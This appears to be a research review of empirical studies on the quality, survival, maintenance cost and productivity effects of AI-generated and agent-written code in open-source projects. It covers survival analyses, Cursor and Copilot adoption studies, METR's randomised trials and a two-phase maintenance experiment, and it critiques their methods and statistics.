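In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared AI-generated files with human-written ones. They found the AI-generated files by searching for comments in which programmers credit a tool, such as "generated by ChatGPT". They used rules, a language model and some manual checking to remove comments that mentioned a tool for another reason, which left 19,816 files. They matched each file with two human-written files from the same repository, in the same language and of similar length where possible.

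AI-generated and human-written functions were about equally complex, with average cyclomatic complexities of 2.62 and 2.47. The difference is statistically significant only because the sample is so large. The AI functions were longer, with 8.2 statements compared with 5.6, and had slightly more deeply nested loops. The paper's first version reported 0.93 high-severity security warnings per thousand lines in AI files and 0.46 in human files, but the revised version reports that security differences depend on the programming language.

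Duplication was lower in the AI-generated code. The first version of the paper classed 18.7% of its lines as duplicated, against 25.9% for human code. The revised version, which uses human code from before AI use, found a wider gap, with 14.3% for AI and 27.6% for human code. This counts against the view that assistants caused the rise in copied code that GitClear reports. Mao and colleagues interpret the human figure as a sign of reuse, such as shared templates, though GitClear also counts a template pasted into ten files against a team. Most of the difference lies in repetition between files. A chatbot that is given one file at a time has little chance to copy from the others. It may also rewrite a function that the project already has in different words, which a search for identical text would miss.

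The commits that introduced AI-generated code were smaller and touched less of the project than human commits, but they needed more follow-up changes over the next 30 and 90 days. Mao and colleagues conclude that AI helps locally and shifts effort to later checking and maintenance. That is plausible, but it is hard to be sure because the labels come from developers' comments. Someone who writes "generated by ChatGPT" above a function may be flagging code they don't fully trust and expect to revisit. The whole file is also counted as AI-generated, even if the chatbot wrote only one function.

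### Whether agent-written code lasts longer

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) examined GitClear's suggestion that AI-assisted code is soon rewritten. The study covered 2,802 merged pull requests from 215 open-source projects, 1,470 of them attributed to coding agents and 1,332 to people. It followed every added line until someone changed or deleted it, or until the end of 2025, which gave each line at least five months. Most lines are still unchanged when a study ends, so the paper used survival analysis, a method that accounts for such lines and that medical researchers use to compare how long patients live.

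Rahman and colleagues' main result is a hazard ratio of 0.83, meaning that at any given moment, an agent's line that was still unmodified was 17% less likely to be modified than a human line in the same repository. By the end of 2025, people or agents had modified 28.0% of agent lines and 34.5% of human ones. The difference came from the tools they call supervised assistants (almost entirely Copilot and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex), which had a ratio of 0.76. Devin's code did not differ clearly from human code (0.95).

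There was no difference in the first two weeks, with a ratio of 1.01. By then, people or agents had modified 8.3% of the lines from supervised assistants, 12.0% of Devin's and 9.6% of the human lines. A two-week churn count would have missed most of the difference between the groups, which appeared mainly after the third month.

These figures give each pull request equal weight. Devin's largest pull request contributed 41.6% of its lines, so a plain line count for Devin would largely reflect that one change. Without the weighting, the overall ratio is 0.91 and no longer statistically significant. The supervised assistants' pull requests were also merged about two months later than the human ones, which weakens the comparison. When Rahman and colleagues compared only code merged in the same repository and the same month, the ratio for these assistants was 0.96, with a range of uncertainty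 from 0.74 to 1.24. Few projects had both kinds of code in the same month, so this comparison is too imprecise to confirm the difference or rule it out.

Other researchers have reached different verdicts, which Rahman and colleagues review in their follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*:

| Study | What it followed | AI-written code compared with human code |
|---|---|---|
| Popescu and colleagues | All lines a commit added, for up to three weeks | Modified sooner, by a small margin |
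| Xia and Miller | Lines, for up to a year | Modified at a similar rate (ratio 1.11, not significant), but more often to fix a defect (1.49) |
| Kraishan | The most-changed file of each pull request, for 90 days | Less churn for Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor, about the same for Codex and Devin |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Pull requests, for 30 days | More often followed by a fix to the same file (odds ratio 1.62) |

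To test how much of this disagreement comes from method, the follow-up analysed the original lines in 88 ways. The analyses differed in how they followed a line, whether they counted lines or blocks, and whether they compared code within or across projects. For the supervised assistants, nearly every version put the ratio below 1, though its size varied. For Devin, the result depended on the method. When the analysis treated every line as independent evidence, 15 of 22 versions found that Devin's code was modified sooner. But a single reformatting commit can change thousands of lines at once. After the analysis allowed for this by grouping lines from the same repository, only 3 of the 22 versions still found that Devin's code was modified sooner, about as many as randomly shuffled labels produced.

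Reverts are a cruder measure of failure. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, compared revert rates for AI and human commits in the same projects. Developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human ones. Aider, a terminal-based coding tool, also had a lower revert rate than humans, but OpenHands, an open-source agent, had a higher one (1.4% against 1.0%).

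On balance, the claim that agent code is disposable looks wrong for code that passes review in established projects. But the survival rate counts only merged lines. If an agent made five attempts and a maintainer merged the last, the rate leaves out the other four, even if reading them took hours.

### Low churn in good code and in neglected code

Liu and colleagues treat survival as bad because they track problems in the code, while studies that track lines usually treat it as good, even though both can describe the same code. The unused variable that Claude wrote in Stirling-PDF lasted one day, so it adds to churn and lowers the survival rate of Claude's lines. Devin's web request without a time limit has survived since 2024 and adds nothing to churn. Judged by churn alone, code whose problem was fixed looks worse than code whose problem remains.

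A low churn rate can mean that the code works and doesn't need changing. Code may also go unchanged because nobody has looked at it, the project has gone quiet, the feature has no users, or developers are wary of editing something they didn't write. Rahman and colleagues found that the code's location also matters. Lines in test files lasted longer, and lines in recently busy files were modified sooner. Allowing for each file's history moved their main ratio from 0.83 to 0.88.

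They tried to tell the two readings apart by looking at why people changed the code. If agent code lasted only because its defects took longer to surface, bug fixes should make up a larger share of the changes it eventually received. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of changes to agent code and 32.5% of changes to human code, a small difference that they put down to chance. But they classified the changes by keywords in commit messages, and their follow-up found that keyword rules agree poorly with human judgement. When they repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data, the finding of extra defect fixes also depended on how they classified the messages. The reasons for changes also can't reveal defects in the 72% of agent lines that nobody had changed.

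Settling this would require applying Liu and colleagues' method to both AI and human code, then comparing the problems left in lines that nobody has touched. Even then, the number of surviving problems would not measure the extra work they cause, because a code smell adds no work in a file that nobody opens. An attacker can exploit a surviving security hole, however, even if nobody edits the file.

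### Errors in labelling

All these results depend on knowing which code an AI wrote, and the record is incomplete. Khosravani and Mockus searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories for the email address that Claude Code uses when it commits under its own name, and found 28,154 commits. Adding signatures in commit messages raised the total to 850,157, so the address alone had found 3.3% of them. Liu and colleagues avoided this gap by using both kinds of trace, but neither method can find a commit that has no trace. In the archive's December 2024 edition, 92,276 projects contained a settings file for Copilot, but fewer than 0.5% of commits showed any sign of it. Another dataset contained 814,522 pull requests opened by Codex, but the archive had only 843 identifiable Codex commits, because many projects squash a pull request into a single commit when they merge it, which erases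 the agent's name.

When AI code is compared with human code, undetected AI commits are counted as human, which makes the two groups look more alike. Suppose people rewrite 20% of AI lines and 40% of human lines within a year. If an assistant wrote a quarter of the supposedly human lines, the human figure drops to 35%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 15. Human code mislabeled as AI also narrows the gap. Rahman and colleagues audited 325 agent pull requests and judged that the agent had made all the substantive changes in 67%, while 22% were a mixture, 6% were entirely human work and the rest were unclear. If such labeling errors are unrelated to how long the code lasts, their 0.83 would underestimate how much longer agent code lasts.

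For Liu and colleagues, who have no human comparison group, missed AI commits make the total of AI-introduced problems too low. Their rates could be too high or too low. A "Co-authored-by" line does not show who wrote which part, so they attribute the developer's mistakes in the same commit to the tool. Labels may also disappear selectively. A developer who rewrites most of an agent's draft and commits the result under their own name removes a case of heavy rework from the record, which makes the remaining AI commits look better than they should. But if the developers who leave the label in place are the ones who check least, the remaining commits look worse than they should.

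The kind of trace also affects the kind of work a study samples. Devin opens pull requests and also commits directly, and Khosravani and Mockus sorted its work by the type given in each title or message. New features made up 45% of its pull requests and 21% of its direct commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of pull requests and 46% of direct commits. Rahman and colleagues sampled pull requests and Liu and colleagues sampled commits, so the two studies may cover different kinds of work even for the same tool.

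## Open-source projects before and after adopting Cursor and other assistants

When a study sorts code into AI-written and human-written lines, labeling mistakes affect its results. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by comparing whole projects before and after they adopt an assistant. They then measure all the code, whoever wrote it, and need only an adoption date and a set of similar projects that did not adopt an assistant.

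*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compares open-source projects before and after they adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can search a project, edit several files at once and run commands. The study found that adopters produced far more code for about two months and then returned to their old pace, while static analysis warnings and code complexity stayed up. The temporary increase in code appears with every statistical method the study uses, but the rise in warnings and complexity appears with only some of them.

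### Adoption dates and comparison projects

Developers can give Cursor standing instructions, such as which library to use, in a configuration file that they commit with the rest of the code. He et al. took the first commit of such a file as the date of adoption. They searched GitHub in March 2025 and found these files in 3,306 repositories. To screen out toy projects and coursework, they kept only the 806 that at least ten users had starred (GitHub's form of bookmarking). Most of these projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. The projects were typically small, with a median of three contributors and 51 stars.

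The comparison group consisted of 1,380 projects without such a file. For each adopter, He and colleagues picked three projects in the same programming language that seemed about as likely to adopt, based on their age and their activity over the previous months. Some of these were matched to several adopters. The match was imperfect, since the average adopter had 1,076 pull requests at the time of adoption and the average comparison project had 266. Difference-in-differences allows for such gaps in size, and they found no significant divergence between the groups in the months before adoption.

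They then followed both groups month by month from January 2024 to August 2025, tracking commits and lines added as measures of speed. They measured quality with SonarQube, a static analysis tool, using each project's warning count, share of duplicated lines and cognitive complexity.

A configuration file shows that somebody on the project tried Cursor, but not how many contributors used it or for how long. Developers in the comparison group may also have used Copilot or ChatGPT without leaving a trace. The estimates therefore measure the effect of visibly adopting Cursor compared with continuing to use the usual mix of tools, not the effect of using AI compared with using none.

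### A burst of code and a lasting rise in complexity

Averaged over all the months after adoption, projects added 28.6% more lines than they would have without Cursor, according to the main estimate. Commits rose by 2.6% and the share of duplicated lines by 7.0%, but neither increase is statistically significant. Warnings rose by 30.3% and complexity by 41.6%.

Lines added rose three- to fivefold in the month of adoption, but the gain was gone after two months, a pattern the average does not show. Warnings and complexity also rose, and they remained higher.

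This contrast arises partly because lines added is a monthly flow, while warnings and complexity are totals for the whole codebase. Suppose a project normally adds 500 lines a month, writes 2,000 in each of two months and then returns to 500. The project is now 3,000 lines larger than it would have been, so its total warnings and complexity will stay higher until someone removes code, even if the new lines are no worse than the old ones. Its users also keep whatever benefit those 3,000 lines provide. The main estimate by He and colleagues adjusts for the size of the codebase, but evidently not completely, since they still attribute a large part of the rise in warnings to growth.

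To see which kinds of warnings had increased, they examined a sample of 195,010 of them from the adopting projects. New warnings about naming conventions rose from 12 to 33 per project per month, and those about leftovers such as unused variables and commented-out code rose from 7 to 23. Logic errors and security warnings rose by smaller amounts, from 7.6 to 9.7 and from 1.8 to 3.8 respectively. Warnings about outdated functions fell from 17.8 to 13.4. This was a convenience sample without a comparison group, so it can't show that Cursor caused the changes, but the pattern fits Liu and colleagues' finding that most of the problems in AI-written commits make code harder to maintain without breaking it.

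### Three methods and two answers on quality

The projects adopted Cursor at different times, which complicates estimating its effect. The main method in He et al. predicts how each adopter would have developed without Cursor, based only on observations from projects that had not yet adopted it or never did. In the appendix, they repeat the analysis with two other methods. One is the older standard method, which can go wrong when adoption times differ because it sometimes uses early adopters as the comparison for later ones. The other estimates the effect separately for the projects that adopted in each month and then averages the results.

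| Change after adoption | Main method | Older standard method | Separate estimate for each month's adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% (n.s.) | +17.8% | −0.7% (n.s.) |
| Lines added | +28.6% | +82.7% | +53.6% |
| Warnings | +30.3% | +18.5% | −10.5% (n.s.) |
| Duplicated lines | +7.0% (n.s.) | +1.6% (n.s.) | −0.3% (n.s.) |
| Complexity | +41.6% | +26.0% | −3.8% (n.s.) |

(n.s. = not statistically significant)

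All three methods show an increase in lines added and no clear change in duplication. Only the first two show an increase in warnings and complexity. He et al. suggest that the third method may be too noisy to detect this increase, because many of its monthly groups contain fewer than 100 projects.

Noise probably doesn't fully explain why the third method's results differ. The standard errors in the appendix imply 95% ranges for warnings of −30% to +14% under the third method and +18% to +44% under the main one. For complexity, the ranges are −23% to +20% and +27% to +57%, so the two methods' ranges don't overlap on either measure. He and colleagues point out that the third method adjusts only for what projects looked like before adoption, while the other two also adjust for later changes, including changes in lines of code. Adopting Cursor itself affects the number of lines, and they note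 that there is no consensus on whether such adjustments improve or distort the estimate.

The Cursor study's appendix includes a request that readers treat the quality results with caution, but its abstract reports a "substantial and persistent increase" in warnings and complexity without qualification. The size of the effect on complexity is also unsettled, because the main results give 41.6% and one version of the discussion section gives 25.1%. The findings that projects added more code after adoption and that duplication did not jump sharply are well supported. The claim that Cursor raises warnings and complexity is plausible but depends on the method.

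### How much complexity it takes to cancel the gain

The comparison of adopters and non-adopters treats each outcome separately, so it can't show whether the extra complexity slowed projects down. Writing more code raises complexity, and complexity may then reduce how much people write. He and colleagues therefore fitted a second model, which predicts the lines added to a project next month from its complexity or warnings this month, its recent output and whether it had adopted Cursor. To separate cause from effect, the model relies on the part of this month's complexity that it can predict from values two or more months old, which this month's work cannot have influenced.

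In this model, adoption raises lines added by 184% if complexity stays the same. The paper calls this a "1.84x" increase, but its other figures fit only if that means 2.84 times the previous level. Higher complexity then reduces lines added, with a coefficient of −0.718. Both quantities are in logarithms, so doubling complexity multiplies lines added by 2^(−0.718), or about 0.61, a cut of 39%.

The paper's text says that doubling complexity cuts lines added by 64.5%. This figure seems to come from an error in converting the coefficient. The correct conversion multiplies the coefficient by the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693) before taking the exponential, and dividing by 0.693 instead gives exactly 64.5%. If the paper made the same error in calculating a 50.3% cut from doubling the warnings, the correct value is about 29%.

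The paper's break-even figures support the lower number. He and colleagues calculate that a "3.28x" increase in complexity, to 4.28 times its original level, would cancel the gain from adoption. This agrees with the coefficient of −0.718, because 4.28^(0.718) is 2.84, the factor by which adoption multiplies output. If doubling complexity cut output by 64.5%, that alone would cancel the gain, since 2.84 × 0.355 is about 1. The following table uses −0.718.

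| Complexity compared with no adoption | Lines added compared with no adoption |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.84 times |
| 41.6% higher, as in the main estimate | 2.21 times |
| Doubled | 1.73 times |
| 4.28 times as high | The same |

A 41.6% rise in complexity would reduce monthly output by about 22%, a substantial loss that would still leave most of the initial gain in place. Warnings would have to increase by "4.94x", to almost six times their original number, to cancel that gain, and the measured increase was 30%.

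These figures are rough. The model assumes that past complexity affects current output only through current complexity, which may not hold. A project that has just finished a large feature tends to have a more complex codebase and a few quiet months, even if the complexity slows nobody down, and the model could wrongly count the lull as an effect of complexity. Lines added is also a poor measure of speed here, because a team that spends a month simplifying its code may add few lines and still do useful work.

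### Why the gain disappeared

He et al. say that debt alone probably can't explain why the burst of code ended after two months, because complexity and warnings rose far less than would be needed to cancel the gain. They think many developers stopped using Cursor or used it less. In their account, people first try it on work it does well, such as quick prototypes, then get frustrated when it struggles with intricate bugs or unfamiliar code. Volunteers on open-source projects can drop a tool whenever they like. The researchers call this explanation highly plausible but can't test it with their data. The effects were stronger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor files made at least 80% of the commits, which suggests that continued use matters.

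Some developers may also have set up Cursor at the start of a large piece of work. Part of the burst would then have happened even without Cursor, and would have ended when the work was done.

In the second model used by He and colleagues, which accounts for how fast a project was growing, the estimated increase in complexity from Cursor is 9.0%. They conclude that projects using assistants may not have more warnings than other projects growing at the same speed. This affects cost calculations, because if most of the extra warnings come with any fast-growing codebase, a team that wrote the same features by hand would have had them too, only later. The 9.0% is a better guide to how much worse the assisted code is for its size, though it depends on the second model's assumptions.

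Companies may see a different pattern. He and colleagues note that managers can keep a tool in use after the novelty wears off, and that mandatory reviews and tests might catch problems before they accumulate.

### GitHub Copilot and the work of experienced developers

Someone also has to review the extra code before merging it. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) studies this burden using the limited preview of GitHub Copilot, which began in June 2021 and officially supported only five languages, including Python and JavaScript. The paper compares 1,660 Microsoft-owned open-source projects in those languages with 1,095 in other languages, such as C# and Java, for a year before and a year after the launch. Xu and colleagues chose Microsoft because its employees were among the few people with access, but could not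 see who used Copilot.

Lines added rose by 17.7% and pull requests by 4.3% in the supported languages compared with the others. Xu and colleagues measured rework by counting the commits that developers added to a pull request after submitting it, usually in response to reviewers. For the same number of pull requests, rework rose by 2.4%. The effect seems to have grown over time, with monthly estimates between 4% and 10% from the sixth month after the launch.

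Xu and colleagues treat this rework as technical debt, but most of it happens before the code is merged. A reviewer who asks for a fix at that stage spends some time but prevents debt. The study's data don't show whether the code that projects accepted was better or worse than before they adopted an AI assistant.

The study also followed 1,699 individual contributors, grouped by how many commits they had made before the launch. The most active quarter made 19% fewer commits afterwards, while the least active quarter made 43.5% more. Elsewhere the paper reports a 42.9% fall for the most active group relative to the other contributors, but this comes from a sign error, as the coefficient of −0.357 means a fall of 30%. Reviews by the most active group rose by 6.5%, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.086). The group also reviewed code in 5.4% more projects,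 a statistically clearer result.

Xu and colleagues conclude that Copilot helped newcomers write more code and left experienced developers to check it. Their estimates support this only loosely. They estimate that an experienced contributor would review about 10 more pull requests a year and make 164 fewer commits, so each extra review would have had to displace about 16 commits to explain the drop. The number of pull requests from experienced contributors did not fall significantly.

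Some of the pattern may also be regression to the mean. People selected for a very busy year will, on average, be less busy the next year, and people selected for a quiet year will be busier. A comparison group cancels this out only if the researchers group its members in the same way and compare matching groups. The paper's equations have no term for how the most active contributors in the other languages changed, so it isn't clear that the comparison does this. Regression to the mean would produce the same steady progression from a large rise among the least active to a fall among the most active. The small increase in rework for whole projects does not have this problem.

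### Autonomous agents

During its preview, Copilot mainly suggested code as people typed, while newer agents can carry out a whole task and open a pull request themselves. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu studied the effect of these agents in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) and dated adoption from a project's first pull request by an agent. The sample included 401 projects with no visible earlier use of AI tools and 117 that had already used an AI editor such as Cursor.

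According to the summary in *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), projects that had not used AI tools before sped up considerably, while those that already had an AI editor gained very little speed. In both groups, warnings rose by roughly 18% and complexity by 39%. If this is right, teams that moved from an editor to an agent added complexity with almost no gain in speed. The estimate for projects that already had an AI editor is less certain, however, because the researchers matched those 117 projects with only 73 others.

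The rise in complexity is close to the 41.6% found for Cursor, but the two studies are not independent because they share three researchers and use the same main method. That method's results conflict with those of an alternative method in the Cursor study's appendix. A replication with the same method can show that the result holds for other tools and later models, but not that the method is right.

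Studies of individual changes report more favourable results. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that agents' pull requests were about as likely as human ones to lead to defects, or less likely, though most of the differences were not statistically significant. It also finds that people use agents mainly for repetitive, well-defined tasks, which should be easier to get right. These results are compatible with the project-level ones, because a project's totals still go up if each change is about as good as before but there are many more of them.

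### Projects with committed instructions for AI

These studies all report averages, and some teams may manage the costs better than others. To look for such a difference, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues checked whether teams had committed instructions for their AI tools to their repositories. These can be a short file of rules such as "always use named constants" or something more elaborate, such as definitions of specialised agents. They divided the adopters from the agent study into projects with and without such files as of November 2025, then estimated the effect of agents separately for each group, among projects that had not used AI tools before.

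| Change after agents arrived | No committed AI configuration | With committed AI configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | +52.7% | +26.7% |
| Warnings | +24.1% | +14.0% |
| Duplicated lines | +15.4% | +14.2% |
| Commits | +37.6% | +27.5% |
| Lines added | +48.1% | +68.7% |

Complexity rose about half as much in projects with configuration files, even though those projects added more lines. Unlike in the Cursor study, duplication rose significantly in both groups, and by similar amounts. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues advise teams to commit at least a rules file and a coding standards document when they start using agents. Writing them takes little time, so the advice is reasonable even if the benefit is uncertain.

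The benefit of configuration files is uncertain. Among the projects in this comparison that had them, only 3.8% had committed one before the month they adopted agents. In nearly all the others, the files arrived at the same time or later, so they can't have guided the agents' work from the start. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues think some teams wrote the files in response to quality problems, in which case the study would understate the benefit. They also acknowledge that teams with the files may have been more disciplined in other ways or used better models, and present the result as a hypothesis for others to test.

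Projects with configuration files also had more pull requests, with a median of 389 compared with 87 for the rest. If their codebases were larger too, the same amount of added complexity would be a smaller percentage increase. The gap between the two groups' increases in complexity could also be due to chance. It is 0.19 on a logarithmic scale, with a standard error of about 0.14 if the two estimates are independent. That is not statistically significant, although each group's own increase is.

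The Cursor study gives another reason to doubt that a file of rules is enough to halve the increase in complexity. Its researchers identified adopters by their committed configuration files, so all of them would belong in the group with configuration. Yet the complexity of their projects rose by 41.6% in the main estimate, compared with 26.7% for configured projects in the agent study. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute differences of this kind partly to the Cursor study's earlier period and single tool, and models did improve in between, but rules that effective should have helped the Cursor adopters too.

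## Experiments that timed the clean-up and the later maintenance

Project histories record commits and lines, but not the hours behind them. Experiments can time people at work, and randomly assigning who uses AI keeps the result from depending on when busy teams choose to adopt it. The meaning of the measured time depends on when timing stops. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, stopped timing when a project accepted the work. Other researchers studied later maintenance by timing a second developer who had to extend the code, or by having AI agents repeatedly extend their own code.

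### METR's randomised trial of 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's trial with 16 developers who worked on their own open-source projects. On average, the developers had contributed to their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

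Because the developers listed the tasks before the coin flip, AI could not inflate the result by changing how they divided the work. Splitting one pull request into three triples a count of pull requests but does not reduce the time the original task takes.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. METR also asked specialists in economics and machine learning to forecast the result, and they expected savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

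To measure how developers spent their time, Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings in segments of about ten seconds. When using AI, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the tool's suggestions, and 56% of developers said they often had to make major changes to its code. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded the attempt and solved it by hand.

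Clean-up alone does not explain the slowdown. If reviewing and cleaning AI output had taken no time, the tasks would still have taken about 8% longer (1.19 × 0.91 = 1.08). Becker and colleagues put more weight on the setting. Their developers knew the code very well, and AI slowed them down more on tasks they already knew how to do. The projects were also large, with unwritten conventions that were unavailable to the tools. The researchers say their results are consistent with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

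### Where METR's clock stopped

Developers reported the time they spent on each task both before and after a colleague reviewed it. If a developer prompts an assistant for half an hour, rejects the draft, writes the code by hand in an hour and spends ten minutes on a reviewer's comments, the recorded time is 100 minutes. The 19% therefore includes debugging, discarded drafts and the changes that reviewers asked for. Subtracting another 9% for clean-up would count that work twice.

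Most of this rework came before the review. After the review, developers spent an average of 15 minutes on tasks with AI and 9 minutes on those without, a difference that is not statistically significant. All the developers said they only submit high-quality pull requests, so they had presumably fixed the assistant's worst mistakes before submitting.

The recorded times leave out the time reviewers spent, which can be substantial. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* that the load per reviewer doubled at a software company. The recorded times also leave out 24 tasks that developers deliberately dropped, 11 of which had proved too hard.

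The trial's largest omission is maintenance. It doesn't count the time spent fixing a bug that surfaces two months after the merge, or the extra time the next person takes to understand the code. Developers wrote 47% more lines for the same amount of expected work when they could use AI, which would leave more code to maintain, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). The projects in the trial also had strict review standards, and Becker and colleagues say that changes merged into these projects rarely contain mistakes. Projects with lighter review would probably leave more of the clean-up until after the merge.

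### The 2026 follow-up and its missing tasks

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. Its 57 participants, ten of them from the original trial, worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR (2026) published the estimates in February and warned that they are unreliable.

| Developers | Change in time when AI was available | 95% range | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
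| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| The ten who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| The 47 newcomers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both later estimates are consistent with AI having no effect. METR still thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because the participants said so. It also thinks its own figures probably understate the gain.

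METR's experiment ran into trouble because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to the refusals. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

A trial can miss most of the gain from AI if developers hold back a few tasks that AI speeds up greatly. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours either way and one that takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. All ten take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a speedup of 1.9. If the developer keeps the long task out of the trial, the measured speedup is 1, meaning no gain. The 1.9 may overstate the gain, though, because the developer might never have done the long task without AI.

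The timing had also become less reliable. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long one task had taken. Others told METR that the quality of their finished work, or the amount of testing and documentation it included, depended on whether they had used AI. Task times don't measure these differences, although they would affect how much work the code takes to maintain.

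METR is therefore changing the design. It is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay, and experiments that give everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but it expects this would deter even more of AI's keenest users. None of the options it lists adds a stage in which someone maintains the code.

Surveys avoid the problem of refusals, but they again rely on beliefs, which can differ from measurements. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. These estimates were of value rather than speed, and the respondents were not the developers in the trial. But METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, which METR suspects is because they had its earlier finding in mind.

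### Whether maintainers would accept agents' code

Developers in METR's trials had to get their code past a reviewer, but benchmarks usually require less. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, an agent succeeds if its fix passes the project's tests. In March, METR (2026) asked how many of these passing fixes the projects' maintainers would accept.

Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 pull requests by AI agents, most of which had passed the tests. The agents ran on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both 2025). Nobody told the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a given change. To check the maintainers' consistency, METR also gave them 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68% of these, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. If they accepted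 a model's fixes for 34% of the problems, its adjusted score would be 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. Their adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the agents' pass rate on the tests. They rejected some fixes for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards, and others for breaking other code or failing to solve the problem. METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes half the time. The estimate was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant acceptance by the maintainers, though the tasks vary too little in length for such estimates to be stable.

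These results show that work remained after the tests passed, but not how many hours it would take. A maintainer may reject a fix over something that takes five minutes to change. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas people usually revise their work after a review, so METR does not present the gap as a limit on what agents can do. The 68% may also be too high, because maintainers could have recognised fixes they had seen before, which would make the agents look worse than they were. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every fix that failed the tests. OpenAI warns that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change. METR checked a small sample and found that the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one of 27 problems.

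The problems were small as well. The human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, while an earlier METR review, in which METR staff judged one model's work on 18 tasks, used changes of more than 500 lines. Becker and colleagues described preliminary results on some of the projects in their trial, where agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of a task right but typically left out documentation and tests or failed the project's style checks. Such omissions cause little trouble at delivery but more during later maintenance.

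### A second developer takes over the code

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether code written with AI is harder for another person to change. Their experiment ran from October 2024 to January 2025 with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers.

In the first phase of an experiment by Borg and colleagues, participants added a feature to a small recipe application written in Java. They produced 76 submissions, 39 with AI help and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 new participants were each randomly assigned one of these solutions to extend without AI. A solution counted only if it passed an automatic acceptance test. The researchers compared how long the second group took and scored the code with CodeHealth, the metric that Tornhill and Borg used in their study of company codebases. They lowered its thresholds to detect smaller differences.

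Developers in the first phase finished in 30.7% less time with AI, measured by the median. Chance did not decide who used AI here, however, because Borg and colleagues assigned it to people who already preferred to work that way. Only the second phase was a randomised trial:

| Second phase | Code written with AI | Code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 | 35 |
| Median time to extend the code | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
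| 95% range for the median | 106 to 180 minutes | 118 to 210 minutes |
| Median lines added | 56.5 | 80 |

People who took over AI-assisted code were 37 minutes faster, but the difference is well within what chance could produce (p = 0.56). The quality scores did not differ significantly either. A separate statistical analysis suggested a small improvement in CodeHealth when the original author had used AI habitually. Borg and colleagues report no systematic advantage or disadvantage for maintenance.

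#### What the experiment could have missed

Borg and colleagues aimed for at least 128 participants in the second phase but got 75. That gave the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a fairly large difference (0.66 standard deviations), a 57% chance of detecting a medium one (0.5) and a 17% chance of detecting a small one (0.2).

The 95% range for the difference in time taken to extend the code runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for AI-assisted code. The comparison group took 173 minutes, so the experiment can't rule out that AI-assisted code takes about 22% longer to extend.

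A penalty of that size could outweigh the time AI saves. If a feature takes three hours to write by hand and AI cuts that by 31%, it saves about 55 minutes. If each later three-hour change then takes 22% longer, that adds about 40 minutes per change. There would still be a small net saving after one such change, but a net loss after two. The data suggest no penalty or a small benefit, but they are too sparse to be conclusive.

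The times are rough because almost half of the participants took breaks, and Borg and colleagues replaced many recorded times with participants' own estimates to the nearest half hour. Only a third of the people assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution, so the results leave out anyone who gave up because the code was too confusing. This omission probably didn't favour the AI group, since that group started with about as many first-phase solutions as the other and ended with slightly more finished extensions.

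The tasks were also small. In the second phase, the typical participant spent two or three hours adding fewer than 100 lines to an application that a newcomer could learn in an afternoon. Some participants called the assignment too simple. Technical debt is unlikely to slow developers much when they make only one change to a small application.

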